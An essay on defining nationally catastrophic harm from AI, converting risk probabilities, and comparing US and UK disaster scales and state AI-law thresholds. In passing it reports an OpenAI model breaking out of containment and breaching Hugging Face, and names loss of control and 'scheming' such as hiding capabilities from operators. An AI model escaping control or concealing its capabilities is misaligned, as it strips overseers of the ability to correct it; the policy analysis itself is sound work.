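# Nationally Catastrophic Harm from AI: Defining It, Estimating Its Probability and Judging Policies Against It

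## What counts as a national catastrophe and what has to be measured

A nationally catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is a harm to one country that an AI system materially contributes to and that passes a stated threshold of deaths, loss or disruption. The possible causes researchers discuss most are biological and chemical attacks planned with AI's help, cyberattacks on services such as power and banking, and AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. No such harm has happened yet. Governments are considering rules to prevent it, and the usual argument for such a rule is that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

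Suppose a legislature hears that claim about a bill. To check it, the members would need to know what the sponsors count as a catastrophe, in which country, by what date, and how AI is supposed to cause it. They would also need to know the probability of that catastrophe both with and without the bill, because the claim is about the difference between the two.

Well-organised expert advice can still leave most of these questions open. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of measure that might lower the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The experts considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least. But they were largely judging desirability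 and feasibility. A measure can score badly because Congress is unlikely to pass it, yet still cut the risk sharply once in force, so the low score is of little use to a legislature deciding whether to pass it.

### A working definition

"Nationally catastrophic" has no agreed meaning, and there is little agreement on "catastrophic" alone. *Question 9*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists reaching consensus on what constitutes a catastrophe among the difficulties of monitoring for one. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, object that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. A usable working definition is an event or bounded series of events to which AI contributes materially and which causes harm to one country above a stated threshold within a stated period.

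The words "event or bounded series" exclude ordinary mortality. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security. Both would pass a common threshold for global catastrophe every year. A series counts as one event if one actor or one failure drives it, as when the same malware shuts forty hospitals over a month. Harm that builds up over decades does not count. The RAND study includes such harm in global catastrophic risk, which is defensible, but it is easier to agree afterwards whether a bounded event happened by a given date.

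AI's contribution has to be "material" because looser and stricter tests both fail. If any use of AI were enough, an attack would count even if the attacker had only used a chatbot to correct spelling. If AI had to be the whole cause, almost nothing would count, because, as Willis and colleagues observe, AI has no physical effect of its own and mostly makes other dangers more likely or worse. The developer Anthropic set a strict test in its first scaling policy, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. It covered only devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model" and "wouldn't have occurred without it". If terrorists who would have killed 2,000 people unaided killed 20,000 with a model's advice, a literal reading of that test would exclude the attack, since there would have been devastation anyway. A test of material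 contribution would include the attack and attribute the additional 18,000 deaths to AI.

AI can clearly contribute to a harm without that harm being a national catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) mentioned an OpenAI model that had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI's role in that incident was obvious, but the harm was nowhere near national in scale.

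"One country" refers to where the damage occurs. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Catastrophic Emergency* covers any event, "regardless of location", that does extraordinary damage to the US population, infrastructure, economy or government. An epidemic that begins in Asia or a trading failure that begins in London can therefore be a US catastrophe, and a US rule for domestic developers might have no effect on it.

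Definitions differ most over the threshold. CNAS grades crises by how well a state can respond. An emergency calls for a local response, a disaster for a regional one, and a catastrophe for one from the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage it. This captures why scale matters, but it also makes the category depend on the state's competence, so the same epidemic could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another. A fixed number, such as a million deaths, is easier to check but suits only countries of a certain size, since a million people are about 0.3% of the US population and most of Estonia's. Official severity scales and AI statutes set their thresholds differently, so a figure from one cannot safely be applied to another.

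Counting harm requires a window, such as all deaths within a year of the first attack, and forecasting it also requires a horizon, such as the end of 2030. An epidemic that starts in December 2030 and kills most of its victims in 2031 may or may not count, depending on how the forecaster defined the window and the horizon.

### National, global and existential catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines three terms related to national catastrophe. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. A "catastrophic incident" is a disaster that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to an area and that may have a sustained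 national impact. This last term is the closest to a national catastrophe, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for it. The Act also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years.

RAND's 2024 study, an assessment made under the Act, covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes over the next 30 years. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so Willis and colleagues use one from a paper written for the United Nations: more than 10 million deaths, or more than $10 trillion in damage. They also consider damage to ecosystems, to economic and political stability, and to people's capacity to live a decent life, because they think a breakdown of government that killed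 few people could still be a catastrophe.

Their asteroid figures show how one hazard can produce harm at every scale. An object about 30 metres across can devastate a city. If the city were American, this would be at least a national-level event. The US Strategic National Risk Assessment uses that term for an incident large enough to test the country's preparedness, which is a lower threshold than catastrophe. An object of about 300 metres can devastate a country, which is a national catastrophe. An object of about 3,000 metres causes global devastation, which would be an existential catastrophe if nobody survived. An engineered epidemic could also cause harm at any of these levels, depending on how far it spread.

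A global disaster is also a national one for each country it hits hard enough. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passes the 10-million-death line and was a national catastrophe in many places at once. But most disasters that ruin one country are too small in world totals to count as global. A country's risk of national catastrophe therefore includes both its share of the global risk and the risk of disasters that would strike it alone.

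Published forecasts are often about global catastrophe, and reading them as national forecasts leads to large errors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who rated 24 AI risks in three rounds late in 2025. On the severity scale in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the level below "catastrophic" includes the collapse of national infrastructure and death tolls of up to a million. The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 people in the United States, by the usual estimate, so if it had struck only there, its death toll would not have reached the top level. A government that used the survey's figures as its own risk of national catastrophe would leave out many of the harms it fears.

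### The terms of a probability

Severity is the amount of harm an event does, measured in deaths, money or days without a service. Likelihood is how probable the event is, which means little unless the period is stated. Exceedance probability combines the two. It is the probability that harm above a given threshold occurs at least once within a given period. Willis and colleagues give an annual exceedance probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest class of volcanic eruption, or one eruption about every 15,000 years on average.

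Forecasters use different periods, so their figures need converting. Suppose events above the threshold arrive independently at a constant average rate. The probability that none arrives is then exp(−rate × years), and the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

At a rate of 1% a year over ten years, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Multiplying the rate by the years gives 10%, which is slightly too high because a decade with more than one event still counts only once. The gap grows with the rate, and at 10% a year multiplication gives 100% while the formula gives 63%. The formula for converting a probability P back to a yearly rate is rate = −ln(1 − P) / years.

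A forecast needs converting for place as well as for time. Asteroids that could devastate a city are a real example of the 1% annual rate, since Willis and colleagues estimate that one hits Earth roughly every 100 years. The chance of such an impact somewhere on Earth is therefore about 9.5% a decade. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its chance is closer to 0.2% a decade, and most of those impacts would miss its cities.

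The assumption of a constant rate fits AI poorly, because capabilities and their uses change from year to year and a first disaster would change how people behaved afterwards. If the rate varies, we have to add up the yearly rates before applying the formula. A risk that starts at 0.5% a year and grows by half each year comes to about 6.4% over five years, against 2.5% if it stayed constant. Any five-year figure for AI therefore depends on an assumption about that growth, even if it is unstated.

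Expected loss is harm weighted by its probability. A 1% annual chance of an event that kills 100,000 people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year. A state can endure the steady hazard for a long time but might not recover from the rare event, which is the reason to also track exceedance probability, the probability that harm exceeds a set threshold. But a policy that halved the deaths in every disaster might still leave each one above the threshold, and only the expected loss would show the improvement.

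The baseline is the assumed future without the policy. It should include the safeguards developers will add on their own and the other laws that will take effect, rather than hold today's conditions fixed. A bill that requires only what companies were about to do anyway barely reduces the risk, however dangerous the technology is. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered both a business-as-usual future and one with "pragmatic mitigations", so a figure from that survey can be interpreted only if its scenario is stated.

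Willis and colleagues mostly declined to give probabilities. They argued that the evidence was too thin for several of the hazards, and that the hazards were too different to compare using a single number. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain and found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years. The takeover finding deserves less weight now because it dates from 2024, when GPT-4 was a current model. Their caution about numbers still seems partly right, but "this bill makes a catastrophe less likely" is already a statement about probability, and a legislature that refuses all numbers can't check it. A wide range with its assumptions written out is better than a single figure or no estimate.

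### When two forecasts seem to conflict

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same country that differ by a factor of fifty. Anna gives 10% for an AI-assisted event that kills more than 1,000 people there within five years. Ben gives 0.2% for one that kills more than 100,000 within one year.

Anna's 10% over five years converts to about 2.1% a year, which shrinks the gap between the two estimates by a factor of nearly five. Her 2.1% is still about ten times the other estimate of 0.2%, but the two use different thresholds. They agree if about one in ten of the events that kill more than 1,000 people also kills more than 100,000. Somebody has to ask Anna what she thinks that share is. She may well think it is one in ten, but if she thinks it is one in a thousand, the disagreement is real and concerns how bad attacks get rather than how often they happen.

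Thresholds also change when findings are reported secondhand. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert survey, defines catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing such harm in 2025–2030. Axios reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet the survey's definition but would not be harm on the scale Axios described. Acquiring a weapons capability isn't a harm until somebody uses it. The same $150 billion is 1.5% of the damage threshold that Willis and colleagues borrowed for a global catastrophe.

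### The order of the work

The threshold has to come first because every later figure depends on it. The second step is to decide which events above the threshold to attribute to AI and how much of their harm AI added. The third is to build a threat model, which names the steps leading from an AI capability or failure to the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of step-by-step accounts of how current systems could come to pose a catastrophic threat. Willis and colleagues organised their own study around such pathways, partly because a pathway shows which links people understand and where they could intervene.

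Analysts can estimate a probability only after they have specified the route to catastrophe. They can then estimate a policy's effect by identifying which step in the route it acts on, how much it lowers the probability of that step compared with the baseline, and how much of the prevented risk returns through other actors or countries. The final task is to judge whether the policy is worthwhile. A legislature that knows a bill would cut the five-year probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5% still has to decide whether that reduction is worth what the bill costs.

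## How governments grade disasters on a national scale

Officials who need a threshold for AI disasters can start with the scales their governments already use for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. The United States published one in 2011, and the United Kingdom updated its own in July 2026. Neither government designed its scale for AI, and the two treat the same attack quite differently.

### The US assessment of 2011

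In *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), the Department of Homeland Security compared 23 kinds of national-level event: nine natural hazards, four accidents and ten attacks. Each had to have a distinct beginning and end, which left out cancer, car accidents and persistent problems such as drug trafficking.

About half of them also had to cross a threshold, which depended on the type of event. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyber attack on data counted if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and one with physical effects counted if it caused one death or $100 million in losses. One death was also enough for a dam failure. Nuclear terrorism and several other kinds of event had no threshold, because the department wanted to include events that might deeply affect the whole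 country even if they killed few people.

These thresholds mark national-level events, and a national catastrophe is far worse. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) counts 12 US weather disasters in the first half of 2026 that each cost at least $1 billion, ten times the 2011 threshold for a flood. Together they killed at least 183 people and cost at least $31.9 billion, and the country carried on much as before. If a legislature copied the 2011 thresholds into an AI law, the law would cover events of a size that weather alone causes about twice a month.

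For each kind of event, the department's analysts estimated how often it happens and how much harm it does. They used yearly frequency rather than probability because some events can happen several times a year. They drew on historical records, government models and expert judgement, and gave low, best and high estimates. Where there was too little evidence for numbers, they described the event in words and left it out of the comparison.

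The department found that many of the events could happen more than once every ten years. If an event happens once a decade on average, the formula for converting a rate to a probability gives a 39% chance that it will happen at least once in five years.

The analysts divided harm into six categories: deaths, injuries and illness, direct economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. They put no dollar value on a death and gave no event a single risk score, because they judged it infeasible to combine such different harms. Officials who used the results had to decide for themselves how to weigh deaths against other losses.

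Suppose criminals use an AI model to write malware that disables a city's water treatment, killing 60 people and causing $800 million in losses. The American system would class this as a cyber attack on physical infrastructure and count it as a national-level event, since one death is enough. Officials would see the deaths and the losses listed separately, with no indication of whether the event was a catastrophe.

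The department acknowledged two weaknesses that matter a great deal for AI. Its method did not model how terrorists change their tactics when defences improve, and where it relied on historical data, it could understate rare but very destructive events. It also compared events only to within an order of magnitude, which is too rough to show the effect of a policy that halved the frequency of an attack.

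### The UK register of 2026

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk has a lead department, which handles the subject day to day. The department develops a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, and a panel of experts under an independent chair reviews the scores.

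Leaving out extreme scenarios makes sense for a hospital planner deciding how many beds to prepare, but it is a poor way to measure catastrophic risk because many of the AI scenarios that worry researchers are extreme. Officials can also pick the wrong scenario. Before Covid-19 they planned for an influenza-like pandemic, and have since widened their plans to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

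The five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. To estimate a malicious risk, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, a procedure that goes back at least to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). AI could change both capability and vulnerability, since a model that helps an attacker write malware may also find new flaws in the target's software.

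The register's matrix plots likelihoods for both periods on one axis, which makes it easy to misread. At a constant rate, an attack with a 5% chance over two years has a 12% chance over five, so the 5–25% band for attacks corresponds to about 12–51% over the five years used for accidents. If an attack and an accident are both listed at 10%, the attack has two and a half times the yearly rate.

The bands are also too wide to measure the effect of most policies. A law that cut a risk's probability from 20% to 6% would leave it in the same band, while a cut from 5.1% to 4.9% would move it to a lower band.

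Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The 2026 guide describes catastrophic risks only in general terms, such as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), gives example figures:

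| Impact level (2025 edition) | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

These figures probably still apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches level 3 in the table. The imagined attack on a city's water, with 60 deaths and losses of about £600 million, would also be moderate. The government rates its own scenario for a cyber attack on water infrastructure as moderate too, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

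Six risks now have a catastrophic rating. Four are a pandemic, a failure of water infrastructure, a national power outage and a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. The register's numbering suggests that the other two are a nuclear accident in the UK and a radiation release from a nuclear site abroad. The pandemic and the water failure are in the 5–25% band.

Water is new to this group. In 2025 the government rated the same risk minor, the lowest of the five levels. It has now raised the rating to the highest because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected, even though the pipes had hardly changed in a year. If officials can revise their rating of a risk to the water supply by four levels, their first score for an unprecedented AI disaster should come with a very wide range.

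Level 5 also has no upper limit. An attack that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 200,000 would both be Level 5. A forecaster who wants to distinguish between AI catastrophes needs further thresholds, such as 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

### AI's place in the UK system

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a bounded event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, so AI has no position of its own on the matrix.

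The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The analysis says that ordinary probabilistic scoring works less well for problems that are continuous and affect whole systems. For each of 26 risks, officials gathered evidence, explored possible futures in workshops and mapped which risks could make others worse. The entry on AI connects it to two acute risks, because AI might help people design biological weapons and carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. The entry gives no probability for either.

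AI's effect on those probabilities should appear in the main register, because at every update the department responsible for an acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect it. If AI makes a biological attack easier, the likelihood of a CBRN attack should rise. But each score covers all causes together. The larger CBRN attacks were in the same likelihood band as a national power failure in 2025 and are in a lower band in 2026, and readers of the matrix can't tell how much AI raised the estimate, if at all.

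Loss of control is harder to place, because it may not involve an attacker or any of the accidents on the list. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register. He did not promise to move them to the national register, and the guide to the July edition does not list loss of control among the new entries.

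### Whether AI should have its own acute entry

One argument against giving AI its own entry in the register is that officials use the register to prepare for consequences that many disasters share, whatever their cause. A hospital with 5,000 infected patients needs the same beds and drugs whether or not AI helped design the pathogen. A separate entry could also count the same deaths twice, once under AI and once under CBRN attacks. Finally, a department would have to write a reasonable worst case for something that has never happened, then choose one of five likelihood bands even though informed people's estimates might span all five.

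But the government already separates risks by cause when it sees a reason to. It lists a cyber attack on water separately from a water failure, and a cyber attack on data infrastructure separately from other disruption to it. Loss of control of an AI system would also need its own response. Somebody would have to find every running copy of the system, establish who has the authority to shut down a data centre, and keep hospitals and banks working if they depended on the same model. Stockpiles and extra hospital beds would help little with any of that. Listing loss of control as an acute risk would make one department responsible for the scenario and require it to defend a likelihood before a panel.

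Dividing AI among the existing entries also makes it easy to miss a failure that hits several sectors at once. The health, finance and energy departments might each conclude that their sector could survive the failure of an AI model, without noticing that all three rely on the same one. The new entry for digital failure, which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, comes close to this scenario. Concern about preparedness also extends beyond loss of control. Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2025 of a growing risk of major AI incidents, including misuse and disruption to critical infrastructure.

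The register should probably split AI risks across several entries. AI-assisted attacks can stay in the CBRN and cyber entries, provided the departments publish how much of each score they attribute to AI. Loss of control should have its own entry, since no existing one fits it. Deep uncertainty about its probability is a weak reason to leave it out, because the register can show a range. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage between 1% and above 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. Officials would also have to choose between the two-year and five-year periods, and the shorter one seems right for a technology that changes this fast.

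### Counts, shares and money

The UK's threshold of 1,000 deaths is about 14 per million people. The same rate would mean about 4,900 deaths in the US and about 20 in Estonia.

Neither a fixed number of deaths nor a fixed share of the population works as a threshold for every country. A coach crash that killed twenty people in Estonia would be terrible, but the state would cope. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, fewer than the scaled threshold for the United States, even for its smaller population at the time. Yet few people would accept a definition of national catastrophe that excluded those attacks.

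People who prefer a count can argue that a death matters equally wherever it happens. Those who prefer a share of the population can reply that a larger country has more hospitals, soldiers and tax revenue, so it can absorb more deaths before its government loses control. One compromise is a share with a minimum, such as 15 deaths per million people and at least 1,000 in all. Estonia's threshold would then be 1,000 deaths and the American one about 5,100. The September 2001 attacks would still fall below the American threshold and would have to qualify through their cost or their effect on security, which is a good reason to measure harm on more than one dimension.

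The same problem arises with money. The UK's catastrophic level starts at £10 billion, which is about 0.3% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) of roughly £3 trillion. The same share of the American economy, which is roughly $30 trillion, is about $100 billion. That is a thousand times the 2011 threshold for a flood, and it happens to equal the damage threshold in the MIT survey of AI experts.

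A fixed sum also loses value. American consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since 2011, so a $100 million threshold now includes smaller floods than it did then. A threshold set as a share of GDP adjusts for both inflation and growth. It is still an imperfect measure of harm to a country, because GDP is one year's output and much of what disasters destroy is buildings and equipment built up over decades. A cyber attack that stops factories for a month could cost as much as an earthquake that flattens a city, but the country would recover sooner because the factories could reopen the following month.

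### Combining unlike harms

Officials who score an event on several dimensions need a rule for turning those scores into an overall rating. The UK government's 2025 edition says the seven scores are "combined" into one but gives no formula. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that the worst dimension counts most.

The rule for combining scores can greatly change a disaster's rating. A nerve-agent attack that kills 5,000 people might score 5 for human welfare, 3 for security, 2 each for behaviour, essential services and the economy, and 0 for the environment and the international order. The average is 2, which would rate the attack as "limited", but it would be rated "catastrophic" if the highest score decided.

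Using the highest score also has drawbacks. Adding a dimension to the scale can raise a rating but never lower it. The rating may depend on whichever harm is hardest to measure. One of the UK's behavioural indicators is public outrage, and the experts who advised the Department of Homeland Security urged caution about the department's measure of psychological distress. The highest score is still the safer rule for deciding whether something is a catastrophe, as long as officials name the dimension that produced it.

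Averaging can also hide a catastrophic risk within a group. In the 2025 edition, the government grouped its most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average position of its members. If five scenarios in a group scored 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 for impact, the group would appear on the matrix at 3, and readers could not tell that one scenario was catastrophic.

A common scale also puts a price on lives, even if unintentionally. At the bottom of level 5 in the UK table, about 1,000 deaths count the same as a loss of £10 billion, or £10 million per death. At the bottom of level 1, one death counts the same as a loss of £1 million. The price per death rises because the money bands grow tenfold from each level to the next, while the death bands grow only about fivefold. There is no obvious reason to value a death in a large disaster at ten times a death in a small one.

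RAND developed another way to compare hazards after the Department of Homeland Security asked it in 2016 for a national risk assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the department's earlier strategic reviews, and the method was partly a response to that criticism. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) aims to describe every threat and hazard in a consistent and repeatable way. Officials then discuss priorities using a summary sheet for each hazard. The sheets are not public.

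For an AI-assisted biological attack, such a sheet might give the yearly probability of more than 1,000 deaths and of more than 100,000, the likely range of costs, the number of weeks that hospitals would be overwhelmed, and the quality of the evidence behind each figure. Legislators who cared most about deaths and those who cared most about the economy could read the same sheet and argue openly about how much weight each harm should get. They would still need a rule for what counts as a catastrophe, and the simplest is to set a threshold for each harm in its own unit and count any event that crosses at least one.

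Some harms have no obvious unit to put on that list. The 2026 register has a new entry for interference in democratic processes, which covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and leaks of stolen information. The worst cases might kill nobody and cost little. If a small group used AI to take over a government without bloodshed, some psychological distress would count as harm under the six American categories, and perhaps nothing else would.

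When a type of harm has no unit of measurement, analysts can use observable events instead. They might count it as a catastrophe if the country could not hold a national election within six months of the due date, or if force or sabotage kept the legislature from meeting for 30 days. These tests miss slower damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but so is a threshold of 1,000 deaths, and either can work if people agree on it before the event.

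## How AI laws and developers define catastrophic harm

Three American states have written the same threshold for AI catastrophe into law. It is far lower than the thresholds governments use for national disasters, but the laws also set conditions on what the AI system did, so some very destructive attacks don't qualify. AI developers have set much higher thresholds in their own safety policies. Two forecasters who agree about the danger can therefore give very different probabilities of catastrophe if one uses a state's definition and the other a company's.

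### The definition in three states

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

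- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same deaths would not count if a smaller model had contributed to them instead. The legislators recognized this gap and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might need further legislation.

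New York adopted the same definition after its legislature had passed a different one. The original bill covered "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording taken almost entirely from California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Route Fifty calls the California law the weaker of the two, but the change broadened New York's law on this point by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50. The amended version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

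Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws make the same three exceptions. They exclude risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. A disaster that began with a lawfully operated military system would therefore fall outside the definition, though a national risk assessment ought to include it. Finally, they exclude harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California and New York also do not count a fall in share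 prices as a loss of property.

These laws define a risk rather than an event, because their main purpose is to make developers assess dangers in advance and publish how they address them. None of them sets a probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", so a developer that estimates the annual chance of 51 deaths at one in 10,000 can't tell from the text whether that risk is material.

A separate term, "critical safety incident", covers actual events that developers must report. These include any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but also much smaller events, such as a model escaping control and injuring one person. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, even if a hostile state steals the weights of the most capable model in the world. *The Frontier Act* (Office of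 Representative Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, would count both theft and loss of control even if nobody were injured.

A low threshold suits laws like these. A developer that looked only for ways its model might kill 10,000 people could miss a flaw that would kill 60, and the same flaw might kill far more under worse conditions. But the threshold is a poor measure of national catastrophe, because 51 deaths and a loss of $1 billion would each rate only as "moderate" on the UK's 2025 scale.

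### Broader and stricter definitions elsewhere

The European Union sets no minimum number of victims for what its AI Act calls "systemic risk". The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry such risk, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's four high-risk domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The American state laws have no equivalent to the manipulation domain. The code's cyber domain also covers help to human attackers, which matters for the case below. The Act separately defines a "serious incident", which can be a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly".

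The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in the US Congress, defines an "adverse AI incident" by the type of event rather than its size. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) includes a loss-of-control scenario, a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon, and a threat to critical infrastructure. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, adds major harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets, and "scheming behavior" such as hiding true capabilities from human operators. The list is a reasonable guide to what officials should investigate, but it is useless as a threshold for a forecast because the probability of such an incident is already close to 100%. For example, the incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face would probably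 qualify.

Developers' figures are much higher. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, since replaced, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is 40 times the states' casualty figure.

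These numbers affect companies' decisions less than one might expect. The usual trigger for stronger safeguards is a capability, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and companies can apply it without forecasting a death toll. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want a risk tolerance to include both a severity and a probability. That standard is demanding for a young industry, but it is the right one for checking whether a company kept its commitments. The scores apply to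 the policies as they stood in 2025, and developers have since revised some of them.

California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk as the state defines it. A developer can still use a threshold of thousands of deaths in its own policies, but it must also consider incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

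The table compares these definitions, and its last column applies each to an imagined cyber attack that kills 60 people and costs $20 billion.

| Definition | People | Money | AI's part in the harm | The 60-death attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (enacted) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | contributes materially, through listed conduct | passes both figures, but fails if people directed the model |
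| New York's earlier bill (superseded) | at least 100 dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | causes or materially enables | passes the money figure only |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | one death | serious harm to property, no figure | leads to the harm directly or indirectly | passes |
| EU code, systemic risk | no figure | no figure | falls in one of four domains | falls in the cyber domain |
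| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | no figure | no figure | incident relates to an AI system | passes as a threat to infrastructure |
| Anthropic, 2023 (superseded) | thousands of deaths | hundreds of billions | directly causes; no harm without it | fails both figures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | makes possible a harm that existing tools could not | fails both figures |

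### An attack that kills 60 people

A criminal gang uses a frontier model to find flaws in a power company's software and to write malware that exploits them. The resulting blackout kills 60 people, most of them hospital patients, and causes $20 billion in losses. Ruined equipment and destroyed data account for $5 billion of that, and lost business accounts for the rest.

The attack exceeds both thresholds in the state laws. It caused 60 casualties, more than the threshold of 50, and the equipment and data alone are worth more than $1 billion, so it doesn't matter whether lost business counts as lost property. But the attack does not meet the definition if the gang chose the target, read the model's output and launched the malware themselves. The clause on expert-level help covers only CBRN weapons. The clause on cyberattacks applies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight,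 and this model did not evade anyone's control.

The same deaths would count if the gang had given the model one instruction and left it to work alone for a week. Many attacks would fall in between. For example, a gang might check on the model once a day, or approve its plan and then leave the model alone. The laws do not define "meaningful", so courts or regulators would have to decide what it means.

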